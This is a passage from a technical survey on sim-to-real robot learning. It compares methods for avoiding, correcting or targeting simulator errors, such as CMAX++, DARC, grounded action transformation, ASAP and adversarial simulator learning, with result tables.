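The method requires a simulator that never overstates the cost to the goal from any state. Jiang's misplaced gate violates this condition because, in the simulator, a robot standing in front of the real gate would have to walk to the false one. If the condition holds, the robot reaches the goal within |S|³ steps in every repetition, and after enough repetitions it follows the lowest-cost real route. This step limit is higher than CMAX's because the robot may have to try a wrongly modelled transition many times before its Q-value is accurate.

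In a simulated test, a car-like robot had to drive 200 laps on each of ten tracks with five icy patches. CMAX finished all the laps on two tracks, while CMAX++ finished them on all ten. CMAX was faster in the early laps, before it got stuck on the ice because every way out carried a penalty. Lifting the object onto the taller table gave a similar result. The results table shows success rates over five versions of the lifting task and the average number of steps in successful attempts.

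| Method | 1st repetition | 20th repetition |
|---|---|---|
| CMAX | 100%, 17.8 steps | 20%, 15 steps |
| CMAX++ | 100%, 17 steps | 100%, 10.8 steps |
| Correction from nearby observations | 100%, 40.6 steps | 100%, 12.4 steps |
| Correction from a neural network | 100%, 56 steps | 40%, 37.5 steps |
| Q-learning | 100%, 172.4 steps | 80%, 10.2 steps |

The correction from nearby observations never failed either, and by the 20th repetition it was nearly as efficient as CMAX++. Its main disadvantage was that the first attempt took more than twice as many steps. A robot that does a task only once therefore has more reason to avoid the transitions its simulator gets wrong than one that will repeat the task many times.

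An adaptive version of CMAX++ makes this shift automatically. At each step, it compares a route that avoids the known errors with one that uses the stored values, and takes the first if its cost is at most α times that of the second. On the icy track, α started at 101 and gradually fell. The adaptive version finished every lap on all ten tracks and was faster than both other methods throughout.

### Penalties for unlikely transitions

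Outcomes in reality are often partly random, so a single surprise doesn't prove that a simulator is wrong. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by changing the reward during training. Their method, DARC, adds

Δr = ln P_real(s′ | s, a) − ln P_sim(s′ | s, a)

to the reward for every simulated step. If a transition is equally likely in both environments, Δr is zero. If it is ten times less likely in reality, the policy loses 2.3 points.

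These probabilities are unknown, but the learner can estimate their ratio with two classifiers, networks that predict whether a step came from the simulator or from reality. The first takes the state, the action and the next state as input, while the second takes only the state and action. Subtracting the second classifier's log-odds that the step is real from the first's leaves only the evidence from the next state. If the first gives a 1% chance that a step is real and the second gives 10%, Δr is about −2.4. The learner trains the policy only on simulated steps and uses the occasional real runs to train the classifiers.

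Like CMAX, DARC requires that good behaviour in reality also be possible in the simulator. If the best policy in reality earns rewards within d of each other in the two environments, the reward of DARC's best policy is within 2d of that policy's, counting a bonus that DARC gives for varied behaviour. DARC also requires that every transition possible in reality be possible in the simulator.

The delivery robot's simulator violates this last condition, because the robot never falls off in it. The probability of staying on the track after a fast step is 1 in the simulator and 0.999 in reality, so DARC's penalty is only 0.001. After the penalty, fast driving still earns 0.999 per step, more than the 0.99 for slow driving. But early in a 100-step episode, each fast step reduces the real robot's expected future reward by about 0.1. DARC's penalty measures how unlikely the simulated outcome is in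 reality, but not how bad the alternative would be. Jiang's comparison of future values takes this into account.

Later work often applies such penalties to fixed sets of recorded data. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the penalties can then only change the scores of existing simulated transitions. They cannot add realistic transitions when the simulated data contain few, so the paper proposes a method that generates new ones.

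### Predicting where the model will fail

All these methods can avoid an error only after encountering it or something close to it. In *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models* (2024), a robot uses practice tasks to learn in advance where its model is accurate enough, and its planner later rejects any transition outside that region. This works only if the region is large enough for the robot to solve the task within it. *Learning Model Preconditions for Planning with Multiple Models* (2022) addresses this limit when a better but slower model exists, by switching to it wherever the simple model is unreliable.

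Some learned models estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. Faroni, Odesco and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling*, trained such a model on as few as five pours from a wine bottle. A real robot then had to fill a container to within 2.5 percentage points of a target level. An ordinary planner succeeded in 64% of 30 attempts, and one that favoured actions with low uncertainty succeeded in 97%. The second planner made 2.4 pours on average instead of 1.2, because it avoided large pours for which the model's uncertainty was high. With 40 training pours, the success rates were 80% and 100%.

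A simpler planner, which assumed that uncertain pours would add extra liquid, did about as well. This assumption works for pouring because overfilling is the only mistake the robot can't undo, but few tasks have such an obvious safe side to err on.

Saleem, Yuan and Likhachev (2025), in *A Contact-Driven Framework for Manipulating in the Blind*, found a weakness in CMAX's spheres when a robot arm has to feel its way around pipes under a sink or objects on a shelf. The arm's model initially contains no obstacles, so every collision reveals an error. CMAX then penalises similar movements from similar positions. But the arm can hit the same pipe with a different movement, or with its elbow instead of its hand, and CMAX treats this as an unrelated transition.

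They therefore trained a network to predict the hidden obstacles from the collisions so far. For instance, if the arm touches a pipe in one place, the pipe probably runs across the whole cabinet. They also tested collision sets, which record all the places where an obstacle could have caused each collision. The table gives success rates over 200 simulated problems for each setting.

| Planner | Pipes | Shelf |
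|---|---|---|
| CMAX | 57% | 33% |
| Predicted obstacles alone | 82% | 89% |
| CMAX with predicted obstacles | 86% | 73% |
| Collision sets | 83% | 52% |
| Collision sets with predicted obstacles | 100% | 94% |

The best planner combines avoidance with correcting the model by predicting obstacles. A predicted obstacle only makes the planner less likely to choose a route, but the planner completely rules out any movement that has already caused a collision. When the planner relied on predictions alone, a wrongly predicted obstacle could block the only route. On a real arm, adding the predictions to the collision sets cut the average time from 360 to 176 seconds for the pipes and from 408 to 138 seconds for the shelf.

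### When to correct instead

Avoidance works best when errors are rare and the robot doesn't need the transitions they affect. A friction error that makes every simulated push move an object slightly too far meets neither condition. The robot can't avoid pushing, so corrections learned from real recordings are more promising.

Replanning after each surprise doesn't solve this problem either. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026), a robot plans how to push objects using a model that becomes less accurate as the dynamics change. Large prediction errors triggered replanning at 10% of eligible steps under the original dynamics and at 56% after the largest of the mild changes. The new plans used the same inaccurate model and did not recover the lost successes. Planning with the correct model would have recovered most of them. After larger changes, even the correct model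 was not enough, because the planner's candidate actions and horizon no longer suited the task.

A model with many errors doesn't always need all of them corrected. In *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023) describe a task in which almost the entire cost depends on one early choice. One model is right about that choice and wrong everywhere else, while another is wrong only about that choice. The first model leads to better decisions, but CMAX would penalise nearly every transition in it, and an ordinary fit to the data would select the second. They propose correcting the model mainly where its errors change the predicted cost.

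## Correcting a robot simulator from recorded real runs

When a simulator gets almost every push or footstep slightly wrong, engineers can adjust its masses, friction coefficients and motor settings until its runs resemble recordings of the real robot. Roboticists call this kind of parameter fitting "system identification".

Hanna, Desai and colleagues (2021), in *Grounded action transformation for sim-to-real reinforcement learning*, point out that tuning a simulator's parameters fails if no setting reproduces the real robot's behavior. For example, no friction coefficient can make up for a motor delay that the simulator leaves out. They leave the simulator unchanged and modify the actions sent to it, which also works when engineers can't access its internal settings.

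### Changing the action

Hanna and Stone (2017), in *Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, introduced this method. For every action a that the policy chooses in state s, two neural networks work out a replacement:

1. A forward model f, trained on real runs, predicts the state that the real robot would reach.
2. An inverse model f_sim⁻¹, trained on simulated runs, finds the action that would take the simulated robot to that state.

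The simulator then carries out

g(s, a) = f_sim⁻¹(s, f(s, a)).

Suppose the policy commands a knee to bend by 10 degrees. The simulated knee does this almost instantly, but the real one lags and bends only 6 degrees by the next step. The forward model predicts 6 degrees, and the inverse model finds that a 6-degree command has this effect in the simulator. A 10-degree command now has the same result in both environments, so a policy trained in the altered simulator learns to allow for the lag.

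Errors in the two networks make the simulated robot's movements noisy. Hanna and Stone therefore use a weighted average of the new and original actions, with the weight on the new action set as high as possible without making the robot unsteady. With a weight of 0.8, the simulated knee would receive a command of 6.8 degrees.

Researchers tested the method on the NAO, a small humanoid robot that plays in robot football competitions. They started from one of the fastest hand-coded walks available and tuned its 15 parameters in the altered simulator, which made it 43% faster on the real robot. A new walk takes the robot into states missing from the old recordings, so the correction may no longer be accurate. Engineers can then record the new walk, retrain the two networks and continue improving the walk.

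*Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control* (2023) uses the same pair of models outside robotics, to correct a traffic simulator.

### Noisy corrections and random outcomes

The method worked for a walk controlled by 15 parameters but often failed for policies that were neural networks. Karnan, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, suspected that errors were accumulating because the inverse model receives the forward model's mistakes as input. They tested this with identical training and test environments, where the original method should have left the actions unchanged, and found that it altered them considerably.

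The reinforced version replaces the two-step calculation with a single network that outputs the change in the action. The network learns by trial and error, with a higher reward the closer the simulated robot comes to the state the forward model predicts. In a test between two simulators, a hopping robot's torso was 27% heavier in the test environment. Within three rounds of correction, the reinforced version did as well as a policy trained directly in the test environment, while the original method barely helped.

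*Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (Desai, Karnan and colleagues, 2020) addresses a different weakness, which is that the original forward model predicts only the most likely next state. When the delivery robot takes a fast step on the real track, it most likely stays on, so the correction would change nothing and the simulated robot would still never fall off. The stochastic version predicts a probability distribution over next states and samples from it.

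They compared the two versions on a NAO walking over turf with foam packing underneath, which made every step a little different.

| Walk | Speed (cm/s) | Falls in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, one round | 15.7 | 6 |
| Original method, two rounds | 18.5 | 10 |
| Stochastic version, one round | 16.9 | 0 |
| Stochastic version, two rounds | 18.0 | 1 |

With the original method, a second round of correction made the robot walk faster but less stably. It learned to lean forward, which works only if every step goes as predicted.

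### ASAP: learning the correction by replay

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, used action corrections to teach a humanoid athletic movements. Their robot, a 1.35-metre Unitree G1, imitates movements from videos of people, including jumps, kicks and sports celebrations. The method has four steps:

1. Train a policy in simulation to imitate each movement.
2. Run these movement policies on the real robot and record its states and actions. The robot's own sensors measure its joints, and a motion-capture system tracks its body.
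3. Replay the recordings in simulation. Place the simulated robot in a recorded state, apply the recorded actions, and train a correction policy to adjust them so that the simulated states match the recorded ones.
4. Freeze the correction policy and continue training the movement policy in the corrected simulator.

The corrected simulator computes the next state as

s_{t+1} = f_sim(s_t, a_t + π^Δ(s_t, a_t)),

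where f_sim is the unchanged simulator, a_t is the movement policy's action, a set of target angles for the joints, and π^Δ is the correction policy. The correction policy loses reward for making large changes, which discourages corrections that the recordings don't require. Its reward depends on the recorded states themselves, so it needs no forward model.

The real robot uses only the movement policy. Suppose the simulated knee delivers all the effort the policy commands, while the real one delivers 80%. The correction policy learns to reduce every command by 20%. To get an effort of 10 in the corrected simulator, the movement policy has to command 12.5, and the real knee also turns 12.5 into 10. Applying the correction on the robot too would reduce the effort twice, to 8.

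Gao and colleagues tried two ways of calculating the compensated command from the correction without the extra training. Both tracked the movements worse than the uncorrected policy. These calculations match one step at a time, whereas further training accounts for the later effects of each action.

All the learning takes place in simulation and the real runs don't have to be scored, so the method doesn't need an automatic measure of success on the robot, which the Jaco arm's training depended on.

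### Comparisons between simulators

Gao and colleagues compared ASAP with parameter fitting and with a learned dynamics correction, a network that predicts the difference between the simulated and real next states and adds it to the simulator's result. They trained in one simulator and used two others, IsaacSim and Genesis, in place of the real world.

The table gives the average error in the position of the robot's body parts, in millimetres. The replay columns show how far a replayed IsaacSim recording drifted from the original. The other columns show how closely the retrained policies followed the hardest movements.

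| Correction | Replay, 0.25 s | Replay, 1 s | Hard movements, IsaacSim | Hard movements, Genesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 80.8 | 148 | 175 |
| Parameter fitting | 19.4 | 77.6 | 165 | 186 |
| Learned dynamics correction | 24.4 | 68.1 | 137 | 190 |
| ASAP | 19.9 | 37.9 | 129 | 129 |

ASAP's advantage in replay appears only over longer stretches. The learned dynamics correction overfitted the recordings, and its errors built up over time. In IsaacSim, the dynamics correction completed only two thirds of the hard movements, while the other methods completed all of them.

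On movements of medium difficulty in IsaacSim, ASAP reduced the error only from 114 to 112 millimetres. On hard movements, it kept the robot closer to the right place, but the posture error, measured relative to the robot's own body, rose slightly from 51.6 to 56.5 millimetres.

The parameter fitting in this comparison was also quite limited. It left out joint friction and tried only three values for each parameter. The mass of the robot's base, for instance, could be 95%, 100% or 105% of its original value. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a more thorough fit would have done.

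Retraining against a corrected simulator could also help by making the policy more robust. Gao and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the actions instead of learned corrections. Moderate noise reduced the error in Genesis, but by less than ASAP did.

### Four joints out of 23

On the real robot, Gao and colleagues corrected only the four ankle joints out of the 23 joints that the policy controls. Training a correction for all 23 would have taken more than 400 recorded clips. The movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. The team settled for 100 clips and chose the ankles because a mechanical linkage there is hard to simulate accurately.

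They tested the result on a kick, which was among the recorded movements, and on a basketball player's celebration, which wasn't.

| Movement and measure | Before ASAP | After ASAP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick, position in the room | 61.2 mm | 50.2 mm | 18% |
| Kick, position relative to the body | 43.5 mm | 40.1 mm | 8% |
| Celebration, position in the room | 159 mm | 112 mm | 30% |
| Celebration, position relative to the body | 55.3 mm | 47.5 mm | 14% |

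The improvement on the celebration suggests that the ankle correction captured a property of the robot and not just of the recorded movements. But the only comparison on hardware was with the policy before retraining. Parameter fitting and the learned dynamics correction were not tested on the real robot, so the evidence that ASAP is better than either comes entirely from simulators. In their conclusion, Gao and colleagues also mention reductions of up to 52.7% in real-world tasks, well above the largest reduction in position error here.

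### A fairer test of parameter fitting

Later experiments suggest that the best correction depends on what the simulator gets wrong. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) compared three corrections on a simulated four-legged robot. The first fitted joint friction and armature (the extra inertia a motor adds to its joint). The second used small neural networks to adjust the actions, as ASAP does, and the third used similar networks to adjust the motors' torques.

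When the test environment differed only in friction and armature, parameter fitting found nearly the exact values, and the retrained policy did about as well as one trained directly in the test environment. Policies retrained with the networks at best matched the original policy, because the networks had far more numbers to learn. When the difference was a spring attached to one leg, no friction or armature value could reproduce the effect of the spring, and policies retrained after parameter fitting did much worse than the original. Policies retrained with either kind of network did better than the original.

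How the match was measured also mattered, because networks that learned to match only one step at a time did badly in both tests. In the test with changed friction and armature, the policies retrained with these networks did worse than the original policy.

Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, made a similar comparison on a single real motor. They used a differentiable simulator, which speeds up fitting because it can calculate how a small change in any parameter would change the simulated movement.

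| Model of the motor | Average error in joint angle | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on test-stand measurements | 0.81° | – |
| Fit of three parameters | 0.50° | 1.4 minutes |
| Network that predicts torque | 0.43° | 2 minutes |
| Action correction in the style of ASAP | 0.41° | 46 minutes |

Kovalev and colleagues fitted three parameters of a small walking robot and retrained its policy. With the new policy, the robot walked 1.64 metres in seven seconds instead of 1.12 and veered by 27 degrees instead of 109. The original policy had trained with the simulator's default motor settings, so the comparison doesn't show whether the fitting beats careful manual tuning. Still, fitting three well-chosen parameters can remove much of the error, and it makes sense to try this before training a network to correct the simulator.

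### When no action reproduces the real result

Correction through actions works only if some action in the simulator leads to the state that the real robot reached. This is usually true for a weak or slow motor, because a smaller command has the same effect. It isn't true for the delivery robot. Even if the stochastic version of grounded action transformation correctly predicted a fall, it would find no simulated action that throws the robot off the track.

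The same problem arises if a simulator leaves out the wind, because no joint command can push a humanoid sideways while it is in the air. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) avoids this limit for a drone by learning the difference between its measured and calculated acceleration, which can represent a sideways gust directly. This extra freedom can also lead to overfitting, as it did with Gao and colleagues' learned dynamics correction. An action correction is more constrained because it can only produce motion that the robot's joints and the simulator's physics allow.

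### When the first policy fails

The recordings come from a policy that has trained only in the uncorrected simulator, so that policy must already work reasonably well. Dao and Fern ran into this limitation with Digit, a humanoid robot that fell over whenever it tried to walk backwards. Their recordings contained no successful backward steps, and no correction they found made the simulated robot fall in the same way. The retrained policy still fell when it tried to walk backwards.

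Adding recordings of the falls doesn't solve the problem. A robot that has lost its balance can fall in many ways, and its policy has had little training in those states. A correction to the simulator can also match the recordings by making the simulated robot fall for a different reason. Retraining then prepares the policy for a fault that the real robot doesn't have.

### Recording without motion capture

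ASAP's replay requires an accurate starting state, so Gao and colleagues needed motion capture. Dao and Fern avoid this requirement by ignoring the order of events. For each joint, they sort the simulated and real angles separately and compare the two lists. If the simulated angles are 10, 20 and 30 degrees and the real ones are 22, 31 and 12, the sorted lists differ by 2, 2 and 1 degrees. They do the same for speeds and actions. The total difference stays small if the simulated and real robots move in similar ways, even if one is half a stride ahead.

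On simulated data with heavy noise and timing errors added, this method estimated friction and armature with an average error of 19%. Comparing the same kinds of measurement moment by moment gave an error of 86%.

Researchers trained a torque correction on less than five minutes of recordings from a real four-legged robot. With a spring tied to one leg, the robot drifted by as much as two metres in four seconds under the original policy and couldn't walk to one side at all. Under the retrained policy, it could walk in every direction with much less drift. When the robot walked sideways on its hind legs, its forward drift fell from 1.2 metres to 0.2 metres.

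*Contact-UAN* (Fey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the replay but estimates the starting state from the robot's own sensors. Small errors in that estimate matter because many simulators let a foot sink slightly into the floor and calculate the force from the depth. In the paper's simulator, raising the robot by 2 millimetres cuts the force by about half. With such an error, a correction policy would learn to compensate for the misplaced foot instead of the motors.

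They therefore train networks in simulation to infer the foot's height and tilt from how the joints and body move. In tests between simulators, robots whose corrections came from these starting states stayed upright for 20 seconds in 97% of runs, compared with 50% when the starting states were estimated less carefully. The networks assume flat ground.

### One correction for many tasks

Action corrections often work only for the movements they were learned from. *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025) extends ASAP by training a separate correction for each group of similar movements. *TAM* (2026) criticises such methods because they may need new recordings for a new policy or task. Its module learns from simulated runs with deliberately disturbed dynamics, so it needs no real recordings.

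Fey and colleagues get more use out of one set of recordings by limiting the correction's inputs. Each joint's correction depends only on the last 60 milliseconds of its speed and of the difference between its commanded and actual angles. Joints with the same type of motor share a network, which trains on examples from all of them. This let the team correct all 29 joints of a Unitree G1 with 6.5 minutes of recorded walking.

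The team then used the same correction for several other tasks. A running policy trained with it used 20% less torque than one trained without it, at about the same speed. At a commanded speed of 3 metres per second, the uncorrected policy overheated the motors within seconds, while the corrected one kept running. With the correction, a policy for pushing and pulling with a set force had 43% less error. The difference was clearest in jumping. After further training to jump higher, the uncorrected policy failed on landing, while the corrected one landed safely.

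Jumping takes the whole robot into states it never enters when walking, but an individual knee may go through similar speeds and loads in both. This probably explains why the walking data were enough. In tests between simulators, adding five minutes of running data to the walking data hardly improved the running policy.

Each correction handles one joint at a time, so it misses effects that depend on several joints together. It also leaves out motor temperature, which changes too slowly to show up clearly in a few minutes of recordings.

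## Choosing which simulator errors to correct

A simulator that fits its recordings well can still mislead a policy that takes mostly other steps.

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a building, and each round trip takes 20 steps along a corridor. A side door would cut the trip to 5 steps, but it is locked. In 10,000 recorded steps, the robot pushed against this door once. One simulator predicts every other step correctly but shows the door as open. A second simulator correctly shows the door as locked but misplaces boxes in a storeroom, which the robot bumped into on 500 of the recorded steps. The boxes don't affect deliveries.

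| Simulator's error | Wrong predictions in the recordings | Deliveries by its best policy, simulated | Deliveries by its best policy, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The locked door is open | 0.01% | 20 | 0 |
| Boxes are in the wrong place | 5% | 5 | 5 |

The simulator with 500 times fewer errors produces the worse policy. In a real episode of 100 steps, this policy reaches the door after two steps and pushes against it for the other 98.

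*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named this problem, in which engineers train a model to predict accurately but then use it to earn reward. In *Mismatched No More* (2021), Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues add that a policy may act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors, as with the boxes.

Removing every exploitable error isn't realistic. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. It proves that practically every imperfect simulator is exploitable, even if the only policies considered are close to optimal. Small reversals do little harm, however. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and every transition is within a total variation distance δ of the real one, no pair is reversed by more than ε in both environments as long as

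1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ),

where γ is the discount factor and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. For ε = 1, an error of 0.01 allows planning about 10 steps ahead, and an error of 0.0001 about 100. But this condition requires the same accuracy everywhere, even for the boxes.

### A game between a simulator and a policy

Dann and colleagues instead judge a simulator by the policy whose value it gets most wrong. They treat simulator learning as a game. One player looks for the policy with the largest difference between its real and simulated values, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. The objective is

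min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|,

where M is the real environment, M̂ is the simulator and π is a policy. The maximum is 20 for the simulator with the open door and 0 for the one with the misplaced boxes.

If the maximum is Δ, the simulator's best policy is at most 2Δ worse in reality than the best possible policy, by the same argument as in the simulation lemma. Unlike Jiang's repair algorithm, the game covers every policy and errors in both directions, so it would also penalise a simulator that showed an open door as locked.

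### What a simulator has to match

Policy values are one of four standards that Dann and colleagues compare. The table lists them from strictest to loosest.

| What has to match | Requirement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories | Every policy produces the same distribution of runs | Infeasible in large environments |
| Single steps | Next-state distributions agree wherever relevant policies go | Irrelevant details still count |
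| Policy values | Every relevant policy has the same value | There are too many policies to check one by one |
| The best value | The highest achievable value is the same | The best policies can be completely different |

Meeting one standard generally means meeting those below it. The last standard is too weak for transfer. Suppose a simulator blocked the corridor and showed an equally long route through the locked door. The best value in the simulator would be exactly right, but the best policy there would deliver nothing in the real environment because the door is locked.

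Matching policy values lets a simulator leave out the boxes, but only for this task. If the robot later has to tidy the storeroom, the boxes matter. A simulator that matched whole trajectories would work for any reward.

### Turning simulator errors into rewards

Comparing the real and simulated values of every policy would take far too many runs, so Dann and colleagues instead measure errors in single steps, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance that probability has to move to turn the predicted distribution of next states into the real one. If every action has only one possible outcome, it is the distance between the predicted and actual next states. For example, if the simulator places the robot one metre too far forward when it pushes against the locked door, the error is one metre.

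They then define an Error-MDP. It has the real environment's states, actions and transitions, but its reward is the simulator's error:

r_err(s, a) = W(P_real(s, a), P_sim(s, a)),

where W is the Wasserstein distance. Finding the policy that accumulates the most error is now an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In the simulator with the open door, that policy walks to the door and pushes 98 times. Dann and colleagues prove that

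max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)| ≤ γ L V*_err,

where V*_err is the best achievable value in the Error-MDP and L limits how much a policy's simulated value can differ between two states, per unit of distance between them.

The theorem, though presented as a duality, gives only an upper bound, so a policy can accumulate a lot of error without any difference in value. In the second simulator, for example, bumping into boxes earns a reward in the Error-MDP. Using single-step errors therefore brings back some of the irrelevant details that the game was meant to leave out.

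Dann and colleagues recognise this risk, and give the example of a search that studies a robot's chaotic movements after it has fallen over. In practice, they add the task's own reward:

r = α r_task + r_err.

A larger α keeps the search closer to states that a competent policy would visit. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Run the data-collecting policy in the real environment.
2. Train a critic, a network that scores next states, to make the scores of real and simulated ones as different as possible. A limit on how sharply the scores can change makes this difference an estimate of the Wasserstein distance.
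3. Adjust the simulator to reduce the difference.
4. Train the data-collecting policy on the combined reward.

If the critic wrongly reports an error somewhere, the policy goes there and collects the data that correct the critic.

### A windy gap and five simulated bodies

Dann and colleagues first illustrate the method with an agent that must cross a square with sides of length 1. A wall with a gap 0.1 wide in the middle divides the square. Wind in the gap pushes the agent down by 0.05 at each step, enough to carry it from the centre of the gap to the edge.

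The first data came from random actions at random positions, few of which were in the gap. The critic gave high error scores to the wall and the gap, so the next rounds collected data mainly there. The final simulator predicted the downward drift. Dann and colleagues expect that a simulator trained only on uniform data would miss the wind, but they don't show one for comparison.

They then tested five simulated bodies, each described by 3 to 23 numbers. The initial data contained too few examples from sensitive regions, such as contact with the ground or joints at their limits. The table gives prediction errors for an ordinary fit to these data and for the new method.

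| Environment | All regions, ordinary fit | All regions, new method | Sensitive regions, ordinary fit | Sensitive regions, new method | Reduction in sensitive regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 | 2.20-fold |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 | 1.55-fold |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 | 1.86-fold |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 | 1.86-fold |
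| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 | 1.74-fold |

The intended trade-off is clearest on the pendulum, where the average error is higher but the error that matters is less than half as large. On HalfCheetah, the error fell by about the same factor everywhere, so that result provides little evidence about targeting.

The comparison also favours the new method, because the ordinary fit used only the biased initial data while the new method collected more, and any new data might have produced some of the improvement. Giving the newly found samples too much weight can also increase the error. On Hopper, the error in sensitive regions was 0.077 when these samples could have up to three times the weight of others, but 0.119 when they could have up to ten times.

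### Policies trained only in the learned simulator

In a second experiment, on four control tasks, each method collected a million steps of data in the "real" environment, which was a physics program. The baseline collected its data with a policy trained only to maximize the task's reward. Dann and colleagues then trained a new policy entirely in each learned simulator and tested it in the real environment.

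The policies came close to the best possible reward on all four tasks with the new method's simulators, but failed on three with the baseline's: swinging up a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with an arm. A policy that seeks only reward probably stops making mistakes after a while, so a simulator can't learn from its data what happens after a mistake.

This is better evidence for how the method collects data than for how it fits a simulator, because the game was used only to choose the data and the final simulators came from an ordinary likelihood fit. A million steps would also take almost three days at the Jaco arm's 15,000 steps an hour, and someone who needed only one policy could use that time to train it directly.

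Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, test error-seeking more fairly, on a larger model that predicts Minecraft video. They rewarded a policy for finding actions whose results the model predicted badly, and penalised it for straying from a policy based on human play. When the penalty was weak, the policy swung the camera wildly. This produced large errors, but training the model on them did little to improve it elsewhere. Prediction error alone is therefore a poor reward, which supports Dann and colleagues' decision to add the task's reward.

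The search did help when the penalty was stronger. The table shows errors in predicted motion on three building tasks that were not in the original training data.

| Training | All clips | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.2 | 37.1 |
| Further training on ordinary play | 25.6 | 31.6 |
| Further training with the search for errors | 24.6 | 29.4 |

Ordinary play accounts for about 70% of the improvement in both columns. Güzel and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, so the rest could be partly luck.

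### Coverage, smoothness and access

Dann and colleagues' guarantee depends on how well the data cover the places where policies go. Let d_π(s, a) be the expected number of times that policy π visits a state-action pair, with later visits discounted, and d_data(s, a) the pair's share of the data. The coverage constant κ must satisfy

d_π(s, a) ≤ κ d_data(s, a)

for every pair and every relevant policy. The largest difference in value is then at most γLκ times the average error on the data.

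In the delivery example, ignoring the discount, one policy pushes against the door 98 times per episode, but only 0.01% of the recorded steps are pushes against it. That makes κ at least 980,000, so the small average error guarantees nothing. If a tenth of the recorded steps were pushes against the door, κ would need to be only 980 to cover them. The search should improve the guarantee by sending the robot to the door. However, the theorem for a limited number of rounds assumes that the data in every round already satisfy the coverage condition. A separate theorem shows that the game converges, but its assumptions don't hold for neural networks.

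The constant L can be just as much of a problem. The paper's formula for it has 1 − γg in the denominator, where g is the most that one step can multiply the distance between two nearby states. With γ = 0.99 and g = 1, the denominator is 0.01. With g = 1.02, it is negative and the formula no longer applies. At the edge of the windy gap, g is very large because one agent gets through while another, slightly lower, hits the wall. So the guarantee is weakest around contacts and collisions, where some of the errors the method is meant to find occur.

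The main practical limit is access to the real environment. In the five-body tests, the learner could sample any state and action, as with a generative model. The policy experiments needed only ordinary trials, but a great many. The search also sends a robot where its simulator is least reliable, which could damage the robot. Dann and colleagues suggest reweighting recorded data when new trials are impossible, but haven't tested this.

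### Other answers to exploitable errors

Ensembles and pessimism need no new trials. An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same data, and disagreement among them suggests error. A pessimistic method makes the policy avoid uncertain regions, as *MOReL* (2020) does. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) used five networks to train walking policies for a four-legged robot. When the penalty for uncertainty was half its best value, the policy exploited the model's errors and often couldn't walk. Doubling the best value often made the robot stand still. A pessimistic policy also can't discover that an uncertain route is good, because it avoids trying it. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) therefore keeps the final policy cautious but uses separate real trials to improve the model.

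Vemula and colleagues weight prediction errors by their effect on value, so their method would ignore the boxes in the storeroom. Dann and colleagues object that the weights in an earlier method of this kind depend on the current policy, so it can miss errors that a later policy will exploit.

In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose using human judgement instead of new trials. A person compares two simulated runs and picks the more realistic one, rejecting a run in which the robot passes through a wall even if it reaches the goal sooner. The comparisons are mainly from regions where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the comparisons were spread evenly.

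In these tests, a program that knew the true dynamics stood in for the person. Learning a simulator from scratch took about a million comparisons to match one learned from 1,000 real transitions. The method targets only obvious mistakes, such as a robot passing through a locked door. A person probably wouldn't notice slightly wrong friction.

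## Using the simulator to learn how to explore

A learner can also use the simulator to decide which real data to collect, without correcting the simulator's errors. Wagenmaker and colleagues propose this for cases where the policy that performs best in the simulator fails on the real robot. They train policies in the simulator to reach many different situations, run those policies on the real robot, and learn the task from the resulting data. These exploration policies don't have to solve the task in either environment.

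Exploration strategies learned in a simulator are useful because a failed policy may produce very little to learn from. For example, a robot that always misses the object it should push gets no data on how the object slides. The Jaco arm could keep learning in reality because the features and policy from its simulator already earned some reward there.

### The combination lock

Wagenmaker and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of the combination lock, a standard example in which only one exact sequence of actions reaches the goal. At every step, an agent either continues or quits. It can quit only once, for a reward between 0.5 and 0.375 that shrinks the longer it waits. If it never quits, it earns 1 with probability 1/4 in the simulator and 3/4 in reality. The two environments are otherwise identical.

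The simulator's best policy quits immediately and earns 0.5. It also earns 0.5 in reality, where continuing to the end would earn 0.75 on average. Jiang's repair algorithm would miss this error because it looks for policies that earn less in reality than the simulator predicts, and this policy earns exactly the predicted amount.

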